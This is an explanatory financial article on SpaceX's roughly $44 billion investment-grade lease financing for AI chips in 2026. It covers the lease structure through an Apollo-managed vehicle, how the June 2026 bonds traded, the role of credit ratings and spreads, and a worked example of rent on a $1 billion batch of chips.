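# How credit markets priced and received SpaceX's $30 billion investment-grade debt for AI chips

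## What SpaceX asked for, and how such debt is rated and priced

In November 2026 the investment firm Apollo Global Management and the bank Goldman Sachs sold about $44 billion of notes to pay for Nvidia AI chips that SpaceX will use, Reuters reported in *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). The financing was slightly larger than SpaceX had first sought. SpaceX had sought investment-grade debt, which lenders regard as fairly safe, but the largest piece yielded about 8.3% a year on a day when US investment-grade bonds yielded about 5.95% on average, according to *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社).

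### The borrower

SpaceX builds and launches rockets and runs Starlink, which sells internet access by satellite. In February 2026 it announced that it was acquiring xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, which develops the Grok chatbot. It paid in shares. In the prospectus for its stock listing, filed in May, SpaceX estimated its potential markets at $28.5 trillion, 93% of it from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June, after an offering that raised $85.7 billion, according to Zawya's *SpaceX turns to bond market to raise capital, reports $100.8bln cash*.

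SpaceX was already putting most of its capital spending into AI in early 2026. Of the $10.1 billion it spent on equipment and buildings in the first three months, $7.72 billion went to AI, $1.33 billion to Starlink and $1.05 billion to space operations, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. By the third quarter, AI also brought in more than half of revenue, $7.56 billion of $14.58 billion. AI revenue was almost ten times its level a year before, as Stanciuc reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, according to Futurum Group. If Anthropic paid that sum in full throughout the third quarter, it supplied about half of SpaceX's AI revenue.

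SpaceX had plenty of cash when it sought $40 billion. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, up from $24.7 billion at the end of 2025. In June the company had reported $100.8 billion, but the two figures may not be comparable because the balance sheet lists marketable securities separately. On paper, SpaceX could have bought the chips outright, but that would have used up most of its cash while it was still paying for data centres and rockets.

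SpaceX and xAI also owed about $23 billion together at the end of 2025, some $9 billion more than a year earlier, and a large part of the increase came from a lease financing for AI with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, according to Octus, a credit-news service. In June SpaceX issued $25 billion of bonds (the June bonds), its first investment-grade dollar bonds, to replace a temporary bridge loan. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, called the company "the in-betweener in the AI capex wars" because it was richer and more established than start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic but lacked the long record of profits on which Google or Meta can borrow.

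### From a press report to a signed lease

The Financial Times first reported on 6 October that SpaceX was in talks to borrow about $40 billion for Nvidia chips, with about $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt. Apollo would lead the deal, and Pimco, one of the largest bond investors, was considering a share. The newspaper described the talks as early and expected them to close in 2027, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that follows the company's filings. SpaceX had filed nothing about the deal, which at that point had no confirmed lender, no rate and no published legal form.

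On Sunday 25 October Musk wrote on X that "SpaceX closed $40B of debt for GPUs", or graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. He added that most of the debt was callable, meaning the borrower can repay it early, and that it would pay for chips arriving in the first half of 2027. He did not name the lenders or give the interest rate.

"Closed" was premature, because a debt deal closes when the parties have signed the final documents and the money can move. On 25 October SpaceX had a binding commitment letter, signed the day before, which it disclosed on the Monday morning in an 8-K, the form on which US companies report major events. The fixed rate would be set at pricing, and SpaceX expected to complete the lease before the end of the year, according to the summary of the filing in secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed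 entity* (2026). Affiliates of BlackRock, KKR and Goldman Sachs Asset Management had promised money, as Miller reported in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (2026). SpaceX could now count on the chips, but nobody had yet sold a note to the wider market, so Musk's post is not evidence of what that market would accept.

The filing also described a different structure from the one in the first press reports. An entity managed by Apollo, rather than SpaceX, would issue the debt. That entity (the lessor) would buy the chips and rent them to SpaceX (the lessee), and the rent would repay the investors. Saturn Funding Trust, which issued the debt, is a special purpose vehicle, meaning that it exists only to own the chips and owe the debt. The debts it issued are called the lease notes.

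The debt was priced in the third week of November. On the 18th the proposed amount was still $40.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026). On Thursday the 19th the vehicle sold $32 billion of bonds in three parts, and on the 20th Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced that the whole financing came to about $44 billion and that they had enlarged it because of strong demand. 财联社 also mentioned a syndicated loan, which several banks share, so part of October's split between bonds and bank loans seems to have survived. Pimco is not among the anchor investors that Reuters named, though it may still have bought notes in the sale.

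SpaceX signed the master lease on 1 December and filed it on the 4th. If any date counts as the closing, it is the date of signing. The lease covers up to $51.3 billion of equipment, of which investors finance about $43.6 billion at an average rate of about 8.28%, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (2026) in the newsletter Second Order by TKN. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) gives the same maximum. The chips should arrive in the first half of 2027, and the leases on them start then.

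### Price, yield and spread

A bond is a loan that its holder can sell. If a bond has a face value of $1,000, pays $60 a year in interest and has five years to run, a buyer who pays $1,000 and holds it to the end earns 6% a year. This annual return is called the yield. If investors grow nervous about the borrower, the bond's price might fall to $959. The borrower still pays $60 a year and $1,000 at the end, but a new buyer earns about 7% a year because they paid less for the bond. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions, so when the yield on a company's existing bonds rises, their holders are losing money.

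Yields also rise for reasons unrelated to the borrower, mainly when interest rates in general go up. To remove this effect, investors subtract the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, which they treat as free of default risk. The difference is called the spread. If the five-year Treasury yields 4.5% throughout, the spread on the bond in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so they would say the spread widened from 150 to 250 basis points.

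On $44 billion, one basis point comes to $4.4 million a year before any principal is repaid, and one percentage point comes to $440 million.

Some press accounts compare a new bond's yield with that of the average investment-grade bond instead of with Treasuries. By that measure, the main piece of the lease notes paid about 231 basis points extra. Its spread over Treasuries was larger, because the average investment-grade bond already pays more than a Treasury. A comparison between borrowers is valid only if it uses the same measure for both.

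Large deals usually come in several slices, or tranches, each with its own maturity, rank and price. If money runs short, holders of senior notes are paid before holders of subordinated ones, who demand a higher yield in return. A call option, such as the one Musk mentioned, also tends to raise the yield, because the borrower will repay early when it can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, and the lender then loses the old, higher rate.

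### Ratings and the investment-grade line

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Some agencies also consider how much lenders would lose if it did not. The three largest agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, use scales that correspond closely.

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Category | Where SpaceX's debt falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Investment grade | |
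| AA+ to AA- | Aa1 to Aa3 | Investment grade | |
| A+ to A- | A1 to A3 | Investment grade | |
| BBB+ to BBB- | Baa1 to Baa3 | Investment grade | SpaceX itself, June 2026 |
| BB+ to BB- | Ba1 to Ba3 | High yield ("junk") | |
| B+ to B- | B1 to B3 | High yield ("junk") | |
| CCC+ and lower | Caa1 and lower | High yield ("junk") | |

All three agencies put SpaceX in the BBB tier, the lowest tier of investment grade, before the June bonds, as The Business Times reported in *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026). An agency can also rate a particular debt higher or lower than the company that ultimately pays it, if the debt has protections that the company's other lenders lack. The day after the Financial Times report, Cape Fear Advisors argued that an investment-grade rating on chip debt has to depend on the borrower's credit standing, the contracts that the chips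 will serve, or the credit of the chips' supplier. The supplier, Nvidia, was already a SpaceX shareholder. On 7 October, nobody outside the talks could tell which of these the agencies would rely on.

The line between BBB- and BB+ matters far more than any other step on the scale, mostly because of regulation and contracts. American insurance regulators make insurers hold more of their own capital against lower-rated bonds, and the requirement rises steeply below investment grade. A junk bond can therefore be less profitable for an insurer than a safer bond with a lower yield. Many pension and bond funds promise clients that they will buy little or no debt below investment grade. Funds that track an investment-grade index must buy bonds that enter it and sell those that drop out. A borrower that slips below the line can lose many of its lenders within weeks, even if its business has hardly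 changed.

An investment-grade rating was close to a precondition for a deal of this size. The junk market is much smaller than the investment-grade one, and $30 billion from a single borrower would probably have strained it. On 25 October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost shut out companies without substantial revenue apart from AI data centres, whereas SpaceX was investment grade and had Starlink and launch income. He predicted that most of the 200 or more neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would fail or merge. This is a plausible explanation of why lenders preferred SpaceX, but it comes from the borrower, and more than half of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from AI.

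Investment-grade debt can yield 8.3% because a rating concerns the chance of loss, while a yield also has to pay for other things. If the earlier $1,000 bond, with its spread of 250 basis points, has a 1% chance of default each year and lenders would recover 40% of their money, the expected loss is 0.6% a year, or 60 basis points. The other 190 basis points pay the buyer for uncertainty about those two estimates, the difficulty of reselling the bond in a bad market, the call option, the work of understanding an unfamiliar structure, and taking a large amount at once. So a high yield on a well-rated bond may mean that the rating agencies were wrong, but it may also mean that buyers were scarce.

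### Where the market's reception shows

Trading in the June bonds is the most direct evidence of how investors regard SpaceX's promise to pay, because no particular assets back those bonds and holders reprice them every day. Their prices can show whether news of the October request made existing lenders uneasy, but not what those lenders think of a note backed by chips and a lease.

That requires knowing what SpaceX owes under the lease and in what circumstances, if any, it could stop paying. The company's filings settle most of this, and they deserve more weight than posts on X or bank announcements because SpaceX is legally liable for what it files. Rating agencies provide a trained outsider's assessment of whether the payments will arrive. They see documents that the public does not, but the party raising the money usually pays for the rating, and the agencies take no position on whether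 8.3% is a fair return. Estimates of what used chips would sell for matter if the payments do not arrive. These estimates are the least reliable evidence, because nobody has yet had to sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI chips quickly.

The November price is the strongest evidence, since buyers accepted it for that amount on that day. Orders are weaker evidence because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for tend to ask for more than they want. *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors ordered $89 billion of bonds in June, when up to $25 billion were on sale. That is a cover ratio (orders divided by the amount on sale) of about 3.6, yet the bonds fell sharply afterwards. Anchor commitments, which are large purchases that investors promise before the wider offer, make orders even harder to interpret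 because they are negotiated privately rather than bid for openly.

Even a firm price does not show how much of the borrowing cost was due to SpaceX and how much to market conditions at the time. If other companies borrowing for AI chips in the autumn of 2026 paid about the same, lenders were charging for the chips and for the volume of AI debt. Any clear premium SpaceX paid over borrowers with similar ratings and debt structures would reflect lenders' judgement of the company itself.

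## How SpaceX's existing bonds traded before and during the request

SpaceX sold the June bonds on 23 June 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading and about fifteen weeks before the October request became public. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks, describes the sale in *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering* as the largest first investment-grade issue ever.

### The sale in June

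The bonds came in five tranches, and SpaceX (2026) announced their amounts and coupons that day. A coupon is the fixed yearly interest on a bond's face value. New bonds usually sell for close to face value, so the coupon is roughly the yield at issue.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Spread at issue (percentage points) | Spread about a week later or sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $7.0 billion | 5.350% | 1.06 | 1.12 |
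| 2033 | $6.0 billion | 5.650% | – | – |
| 2036 | $6.0 billion | 5.875% | 1.40 | above 1.60 |
| 2046 | $2.5 billion | 6.600% | – | 1.93 |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 6.650% | 1.75 | 2.01 |

The average coupon is about 5.86%, or $1.46 billion of interest a year. The bridge loan that the bonds replaced had cost about 4.5%, according to Stanciuc. SpaceX had used that loan to retire about $17.5 billion of junk debt, inherited from X and xAI, that carried roughly twice the loan's rate. Some of the money that investment-grade buyers lent in June therefore went indirectly to repaying junk lenders.

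The bonds are unsecured and rank equally with all of SpaceX's other unsubordinated debts, including any it takes on later. If SpaceX failed, lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid from those assets first, and the June buyers would share what was left with all other lenders of their rank. The buyers therefore had reason to care how much more the company meant to borrow.

Banks sell a new bond by naming a starting spread, called price talk, and collecting orders. If orders are heavy, they cut the spread, and some investors then reduce their orders or leave. The SpaceX sale followed this pattern. Price talk fell by about a quarter of a point on the 2036 and 2056 bonds, to 1.40 and 1.75 points respectively, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX’s Shortest-Dated Debt Is Biggest Lure in $25 Billion Sale* (2026).

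Orders peaked at about $89 billion and had dropped to $73 billion when the deal priced, according to a Bloomberg article in Treasury & Risk (2026). The Standard carried a Reuters report in which a person put orders at nearly $85 billion, which may be a count from a different hour. The $73 billion figure is more useful because it measures demand at the final price. It gives a cover ratio of 2.9, while high-grade deals in 2026 had averaged about four. Demand was strongest for the 2031 bond and fell most for the 20- and 30-year bonds.

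Investors also charged SpaceX more than its rating alone would suggest. BBB bonds then had an average spread of about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.40 points on SpaceX's 2036 bond. Ten-year notes from Intel, a technology company with a similar rating, traded about half a point below SpaceX's, according to Quartz. On $6 billion of bonds, half a point is $30 million a year in interest.

Both articles attribute the premium to SpaceX's negative cash flow. SpaceX spent $14.12 billion more than it took in during 2025, up from $5.39 billion the year before, and a KeyBanc Capital Markets analyst expected the gap to reach about $28 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion*. S&P expected the outflow to last through 2030. A company in that position can repay old debt only by using up its cash, selling shares or borrowing again.

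### The first days of trading

The bonds began to fall almost at once. By late Thursday 25 June their holders had lost about $305 million relative to Treasuries, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026), and traders could not recall another recent deal whose spread had widened so sharply. By Friday the loss was about $400 million, or 1.6% of the issue, 鲍 reported in *IPO后又天量发债“惹毛”市场，SpaceX债券直逼“垃圾级”，跌速之快让交易员惊讶* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The sale was due to settle that Friday, so much of the loss came before buyers had paid.

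Treasury yields do not explain the fall. The 2036 bond's yield rose from 5.875% to nearly 6%, while its spread over Treasuries rose more, from 1.40 to more than 1.60 percentage points, so the Treasury yield must have slipped slightly. The stock market does not explain the fall either, at least on those days. SpaceX's shares had dropped 16% on the Monday, before the bonds priced, and were fairly steady afterwards.

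Long bonds accounted for most of the losses. A rise in yield lowers the price of a 30-year bond much more than that of a five-year bond, because the buyer is stuck with the old coupon for longer. The spread on the 2056 bond widened by 0.26 percentage points, which lowers its price by about 3.4%, or nearly $120 million across the tranche. Connect CRE's *Inside SpaceX's Rocky $25B Debt Debut* puts the widening on the 2031 bond at 0.06 points. That lowers its price by about a quarter of 1%, or $18 million, even though the tranche is twice the size. Lenders were still fairly comfortable lending to SpaceX for five years, but much less comfortable lending for 30.

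Traders blamed the selling on "fast money", meaning hedge funds and others that order new bonds intending to resell them within days. New bonds often rise a little after a sale because banks set the yield slightly high to make sure everything sells. If too many buyers plan to resell, there are not enough long-term holders to buy the bonds from them. Some of the selling may also have come from hedge funds adjusting short positions (bets on a fall). Credit-default swaps on SpaceX, which pay out if the company defaults, had begun to trade actively that week and gave investors another way to bet against the company or insure themselves.

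The fast-money explanation fits the numbers quite well. Price talk began at a spread of about 1.65 points on the 2036 bond and about 2.0 on the 2056 bond, and both traded close to those levels by the Friday. The banks had cut the spread by a quarter of a point because the order book was large, and it widened by about the same amount within three days. On this reading, the starting spread was about right, and the orders that justified the cut came largely from investors who did not want to hold the bonds.

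That can't fully explain the fall, though. Nvidia's $25 billion bond sale the same month also drew strong demand, yet spreads on its long bonds had widened by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the extra fall in SpaceX's bonds must have come from doubts about the company or from the difficulty of valuing it.

These early figures also deserve some caution because corporate bonds have no central exchange, and dealers quote prices privately to institutions. The widest figure in the Bloomberg article, 0.28 points on the 2056 bond, was one large dealer's quote. SpaceX had sold the bonds only to large institutions and to buyers outside the United States, which narrows the market further. But the spreads that 鲍 took from MarketAxess, an electronic bond-trading platform, are nearly the same as the dealer's, so there is little doubt about the size of the move.

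### From July to November

Conditions for AI borrowers got worse in July. Amazon had to add about a fifth of a percentage point of yield to the longest part of a $25 billion sale, and its orders came to only 2.5 times the bonds on offer, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a JPMorgan estimate that SpaceX would raise $375 billion of debt between 2026 and 2030, fifteen times the June sale. Investors who believe such a forecast can wait for the next bond and ask for a higher yield, and holders who expect many new bonds may sell their old ones first. Spreads can therefore rise even if investors are just as confident that SpaceX will repay.

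By late November the 2031 bond, the tranche investors had liked best, yielded about 7.2%, up from 5.35% at issue. At that yield a bond with a $1,000 face value sells for about $930, so a June buyer had lost about 7% of the purchase price, before counting interest.

Interest rates had risen generally, so only part of the 1.85-percentage-point rise was specific to SpaceX. The Treasury part can be roughly estimated from the average yield on US investment-grade bonds, which was about 5.95% when the lease notes priced. If those bonds yielded 0.8 to 1.2 points more than Treasuries on average, Treasuries yielded about 4.75% to 5.15%.

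| Date (2026) | Bond | Yield | Treasury yield | SpaceX's spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 2036 | 5.875% | about 4.48% | 1.40 |
| 26 June | 2036 | nearly 6% | about 4.4% | above 1.60 |
| 23 June | 2031 | 5.35% | about 4.29% | 1.06 |
| Late November | 2031 | about 7.2% | 4.75% to 5.15% (estimate) | 2.05 to 2.45 (estimate) |

On these estimates, SpaceX's five-year spread had roughly doubled, and the increase accounts for between half and three quarters of the rise in yield. This probably understates the increase in the spread. The average investment-grade bond matures in more than five years, and longer Treasuries yielded more than shorter ones in June. If that was still true in November, the five-year Treasury yield was lower than the table shows, and SpaceX's spread was wider.

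In June, SpaceX's 2031 bond yielded about the same as an average investment-grade bond, or very slightly more. In late November it yielded about 1.25 percentage points more. Neither Treasury yields nor a general fall in corporate bond prices can explain that gap, so something particular to SpaceX, or to companies borrowing for AI, had raised the bond's yield relative to the market.

It is harder to tell how much of this the October request caused. A clean test would compare the bonds' spread on 5 October, the day before the Financial Times report, with their spread a day or two after it. The November yield dates from seven weeks after the report and reflects five months of other news, including the July slump in demand and the sale of some $44 billion of competing debt that SpaceX also has to pay for. The request very probably hurt the bonds, since it confirmed that the forecast borrowing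 was coming, but the yield alone doesn't show how much.

The fall in the June bonds also affects how to read the first reports of the new debt's cost, which compared it with June rates. *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported on 22 October that SpaceX would pay sharply more than in June. Four days later, *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) compared the highest rate on the June bonds, 6.65%, with the highest on the new debt, up to 8.75%. By late November, even SpaceX's five-year bond yielded more than 6.65%. Much of the apparent premium therefore reflected a rise in SpaceX's borrowing costs that would have applied to a plain unsecured bond too. The premium for the chips and the lease is the gap in yield between the new debt and the old bonds on the same day, which was much smaller than 200 basis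 points.

### Did the bonds "already trade like junk"?

According to one October headline, SpaceX's bonds "already trade like junk". The claim is that investors were demanding as large a spread from SpaceX as from companies rated BB.

A version of the claim was already circulating in June, when 鲍 noted that SpaceX's 2046 and 2056 bonds had spreads of 1.93 and 2.01 percentage points, above the BB average of 1.67 reported by Ice Data Services. The figures are correct, but the comparison isn't fair, because junk-rated companies mostly borrow for ten years or less, and lenders ask for a larger spread on a longer loan to the same company. Much of the gap between a 30-year SpaceX bond and an average BB bond comes from the SpaceX bond's longer maturity.

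The shorter bonds are a better test, and in June they did not trade like junk, though the 2036 bond came close. The 2031 bond's spread of 1.12 points was more than half a point below the BB average and close to the BBB average of 1.0. The 2036 bond's spread was a little over 1.60 points, which was 0.6 points above the BBB average and within a tenth of a point of the BB average, so investors lending for ten years were already treating SpaceX almost like a junk borrower.

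By late November the claim was probably true of the 2031 bond as well. Its estimated spread of 2.05 to 2.45 points was well above June's BB average. BB spreads may have widened since then, and only the BB average for the same day would settle the question. But in June an average BB bond paid about two thirds of a point more than an average BBB bond, and in November SpaceX's five-year bond paid 1.25 points more than the average investment-grade bond. SpaceX could have been trading better than BB only if the gap between junk and investment-grade spreads had widened a great deal since the summer. The evidence for October is less clear, and the headline was perhaps a few weeks early for the short bonds.

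A bond that trades like junk but keeps its investment-grade rating is in a much less serious position than one rated junk. Bond indices and insurance regulators go by the rating, so nobody has to sell a BBB bond because its spread has widened. A wide spread is also a poor forecast of default. If the November spread was 2.25 points, lenders would recover 40% of their money, and the spread paid only for default, investors would be expecting a 3.75% chance of default each year. The same calculation for June gives about 1.8%. Both figures are upper limits, because a spread pays for more than default. The spread roughly doubled from June to November, but the default risk may have risen by much less.

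### Who was right in June

The sceptics mostly argued that lenders share in SpaceX's failures but not its successes. "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't," said Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management. Michael Campion, a portfolio manager at PGIM, said that investment-grade lenders were used to lending against actual rather than expected cash flow. James Dow of London Business School was more worried about the company's dependence on Elon Musk, for whom it has no succession plan. He thought this made its long-dated debt much less attractive.

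Mark Dowding of RBC BlueBay wrote that bondholders had evidently concluded that the loss-making company would return to borrow a great deal more. It did so in October, seeking $40 billion. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management had expected the spread to widen after the sale, but not by so much. He blamed the size of the fall on a "perfect storm" of falling shares, an enlarged issue and investors who were still working out how to price the company. Such pressures usually ease, and if short-term investors had been the main problem, the bonds should have recovered once they had sold. Five months later, however, the 2031 bond was far lower than it had been in June.

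Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer at Allianz, said that selling $25 billion of bonds so soon after a record share offering was a clear sign of "bubble territory" (Financial Times, cited in Borse, 2026). The later fall in the bonds' price is consistent with his view, but it could also mean that there was simply too much debt for the market to absorb.

Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, saw a chance for investors to buy bonds from a first-time borrower and diversify across more AI-linked companies. The trade went badly. DiMauro and Hoffman took October's higher rates as a sign of nervousness across the AI industry, and a bond hurt by the same nervousness as other AI-linked bonds provides little diversification.

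The stronger argument for the bonds was that SpaceX could repay them. It had about $100 billion in cash and could sell more shares, and the rating agencies had said it could cut investment to protect its grades. Brett Kozlowski of GW&K Investment Management was more guarded. He called SpaceX a "'trust me' story" and expected bondholders to put up with a lot of noise in the headlines even if Musk and the company did well. Later trading doesn't show whether the repayment argument is right. None of the bonds falls due before 2031, and an investor who holds one to the end and is paid in full loses nothing from the fall in its price except the chance to have bought it for less. Only the idea that SpaceX would slow its spending to keep lenders happy has weakened, because in the autumn, with its bonds already down, it chose to take on tens of billions of dollars of new payments for more chips.

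## What the filings say SpaceX must pay

SpaceX described these payments in its two 8-K filings, on the October commitment letter and the December lease. Second Order by TKN and *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) both cover the December terms in detail, and their figures agree. For October, Second Order by TKN also agrees with the automated summary on secwatch.observer.

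SpaceX owes nothing on the lease notes themselves, but its rent covers the whole of the borrowed money plus interest.

### From the investors to the chips and back

Investors buy notes from Saturn Funding Trust, the vehicle that Apollo manages. Before the vehicle buys a batch of equipment, SpaceX pays it 15% of the price as "initial rent". The vehicle adds the other 85% from the investors' money and pays the suppliers. When the batch reaches a data centre that SpaceX chooses, a separate lease schedule starts for it, and SpaceX pays rent every quarter for about five years. The vehicle uses the rent to pay its noteholders. Once SpaceX has paid everything, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum.

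In its December filing, SpaceX referred only to "GPU pods and related equipment". It did not name the chip maker or the server builder, or say which data centres would house the equipment. Apollo and Goldman Sachs told Reuters that the money would pay for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, for use in SpaceX's data centres on the ground.

In an ordinary three-year car lease, the customer pays for three years' wear and then returns the car, and the leasing company bears the risk that it will sell for less than expected. Under SpaceX's lease, the rent repays everything the investors put in, so they do not need the chips to be worth anything after five years. SpaceX keeps whatever value remains. Second Order by TKN fairly calls this "ownership paid for in instalments". Similarly, American commercial law generally treats a lease as a sale on credit, with the goods as security, if the user cannot cancel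 its payments and can keep the goods for next to nothing.

SpaceX signed the master lease itself, so it has no subsidiary's rent to guarantee, and the reported terms do not make it a guarantor of the notes. If the vehicle failed to pay its noteholders, they would have a claim on the vehicle, which would have a claim on SpaceX for any unpaid rent. The lack of a guarantee would matter only if the vehicle lost money for a reason unrelated to SpaceX, such as an unexpected tax bill. SpaceX must pay rent whether or not the chips earn anything, under a hell-or-high-water clause (a term obliging the user to pay in full even if the equipment fails) that helped the notes' rating. The lease also contains the usual events of default, so SpaceX would face consequences if it left rent unpaid for long.

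SpaceX pays for power, buildings and staff on top of the rent, and it earns nothing from a batch of chips until it has a powered hall to put them in. At the end of September it had 1.7 gigawatts of installed computing capacity, up from 0.6 a year earlier, measured by the power that its chips and their supporting equipment draw. SpaceX listed the difficulty of obtaining enough power among the risks in its quarterly report.

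The notes priced months before the chips arrive and the quarterly rent starts. If investors hand over all their money at the start, the vehicle will owe them interest for months before it receives any quarterly rent. Four months' interest on $43.6 billion at 8.28% is $1.2 billion. The vehicle may avoid most of this interest by drawing the money only as it buys chips, or it may have set some of the money aside to pay it. Second Order by TKN lists no separate charge to SpaceX for those months.

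### What changed between October and December

| | Commitment letter, 24 October | Master lease, 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Money from investors | about $40 billion | about $43.6 billion |
| Cost of equipment | about $40 billion (implied) | up to $51.3 billion |
| Paid by SpaceX before purchase | nothing | 15%, up to $7.7 billion |
| Principal repaid each quarter | one-twentieth | one-nineteenth |
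| Interest rate | to be fixed at pricing | about 8.28% on average |
| Length of each lease schedule | 5 to 5.25 years | about 5 years |

The December figures are consistent with one another. Fifteen per cent of $51.3 billion is $7.7 billion, and the remaining 85% is $43.6 billion.

The upfront payment is the most important change. Under the October terms, SpaceX would have paid nothing before the chips arrived, and investors would have paid for all of them. Under the signed lease, the upfront payment means a batch of chips can lose 15% of its value before it is worth less than the debt on it. Lenders probably asked for this cushion, because SpaceX had little reason to offer it.

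The change from twentieths to nineteenths probably follows from the initial rent. As of October, SpaceX was to pay at the start of each quarter, making 20 payments over five years, with the first on day one. The initial rent seems to have replaced that first payment, leaving 19. This would also explain why each lease lasts about five years, although 19 quarters are only four and three-quarter years.

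Most of the extra money for the enlargement is to come from SpaceX, although Apollo and Goldman Sachs attributed the enlargement to investors' demand. The equipment budget rose by $11.3 billion, or 28%, between October and December. SpaceX is to provide $7.7 billion of that and investors $3.6 billion, which increases the investors' original lending commitment by only 9%. The October budget of $40 billion was a round number, so this split is approximate.

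### A $1 billion batch

Suppose the vehicle buys a batch of chips for $1 billion. SpaceX pays $150 million first, and the investors' money covers the other $850 million. Each quarter SpaceX repays one-nineteenth of the $850 million, or $44.7 million. It also pays interest at 8.28% a year, or 2.07% a quarter, on whatever it still owes.

| Quarter | Owed at the start ($ million) | Principal | Interest | Total rent |
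|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850.0 | 44.7 | 17.6 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 805.3 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 61.4 |
| 10 | 447.4 | 44.7 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| 19 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 0.9 | 45.7 |
| All 19 | | 850.0 | 176.0 | 1,026.0 |

The rent falls by about $0.9 million each quarter because SpaceX pays interest on a smaller balance. The balance starts at $850 million and falls by one nineteenth of that amount each quarter, so the 19 opening balances add up to $8.5 billion. Quarterly interest of 2.07% on those balances totals $176 million. Including the upfront payment, principal and interest, SpaceX spends $1.176 billion on a $1 billion batch.

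Interest falls as SpaceX repays the principal. Multiplying $850 million by 8.28% and then by 4.75 years ignores those repayments and gives $334 million, nearly double the true figure. The table assumes that SpaceX pays the first instalment one quarter after the lease on the batch begins. If it pays on the first day instead, it owes no interest on that instalment and slightly less interest in every later quarter, so the total drops to about $158 million.

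The average dollar stays on loan for ten quarters, or two and a half years, while an ordinary five-year bond keeps the whole sum on loan until it matures. So if the vehicle repays the lease notes as the rent comes in, investors who buy them depend on SpaceX for a shorter time than holders of its 2031 bond. SpaceX, however, has to find the money sooner than it would with an ordinary bond.

If the vehicle buys all $51.3 billion of equipment, SpaceX will pay $7.7 billion upfront, repay $43.6 billion and pay about $9.0 billion in interest, for a total of $60.3 billion. Second Order by TKN estimates the rent at close to $3.2 billion a quarter when every batch is running, with about $2.3 billion going to principal and $0.9 billion to interest. That rent equals 42% of SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

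Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, would cover the rent. But SpaceX was already due that money before it had any of the new chips, and the contract ends in May 2029, more than two years before the last rent payments. So SpaceX will need other customers, or profitable uses of its own, for at least the later part of each lease.

These totals are maximums. SpaceX owes proportionately less if the vehicle buys less equipment. If deliveries are late, both the upfront payments and the rent start later.

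### Why reports give different sums

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $40 billion | Principal that SpaceX expected to repay under the October commitment letter |
| $32 billion | Bonds that the vehicle sold on 19 November |
| $43.6 billion | Investors' share of the equipment's cost under the signed lease |
| $51.3 billion | The most that the equipment can cost, including SpaceX's 15% |
| $60.3 billion | Everything SpaceX would pay, including interest |

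The "about $44 billion" of notes that Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced is almost certainly the $43.6 billion rounded up. Reports that give $43 billion have dropped the decimal.

Headlines that describe a "$51.3 billion financing" overstate the borrowing by the $7.7 billion that SpaceX itself pays. Coincidentally, SpaceX also had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September.

### The bank loans and the subordinated notes

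Under the signed lease, SpaceX owes only rent, so it did not borrow October's planned $10 billion from banks as part of this deal. Any bank loan would have to be the vehicle's debt, which SpaceX's rent would repay along with the notes.

There is some evidence that such a loan exists. The bonds account for $32 billion of the total, which leaves $11.6 billion. That is close to October's split of three quarters bonds and one quarter bank loans, and 财联社 mentioned a syndicated loan. But Reuters describes the whole $44 billion as senior and subordinated notes, with no loan. The $11.6 billion could equally be notes that the anchor investors had agreed to buy. Or perhaps the lenders took their share of the debt in a form that one source calls a loan and the other a note. On balance, if the bank loans survived at all, they seem to be debt of the vehicle and not a separate debt of SpaceX.

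Reuters gives only a combined total for the senior and subordinated notes. If the $32 billion of bonds were all senior, the subordinated notes would total at most $11.6 billion, a little over a quarter of the debt.

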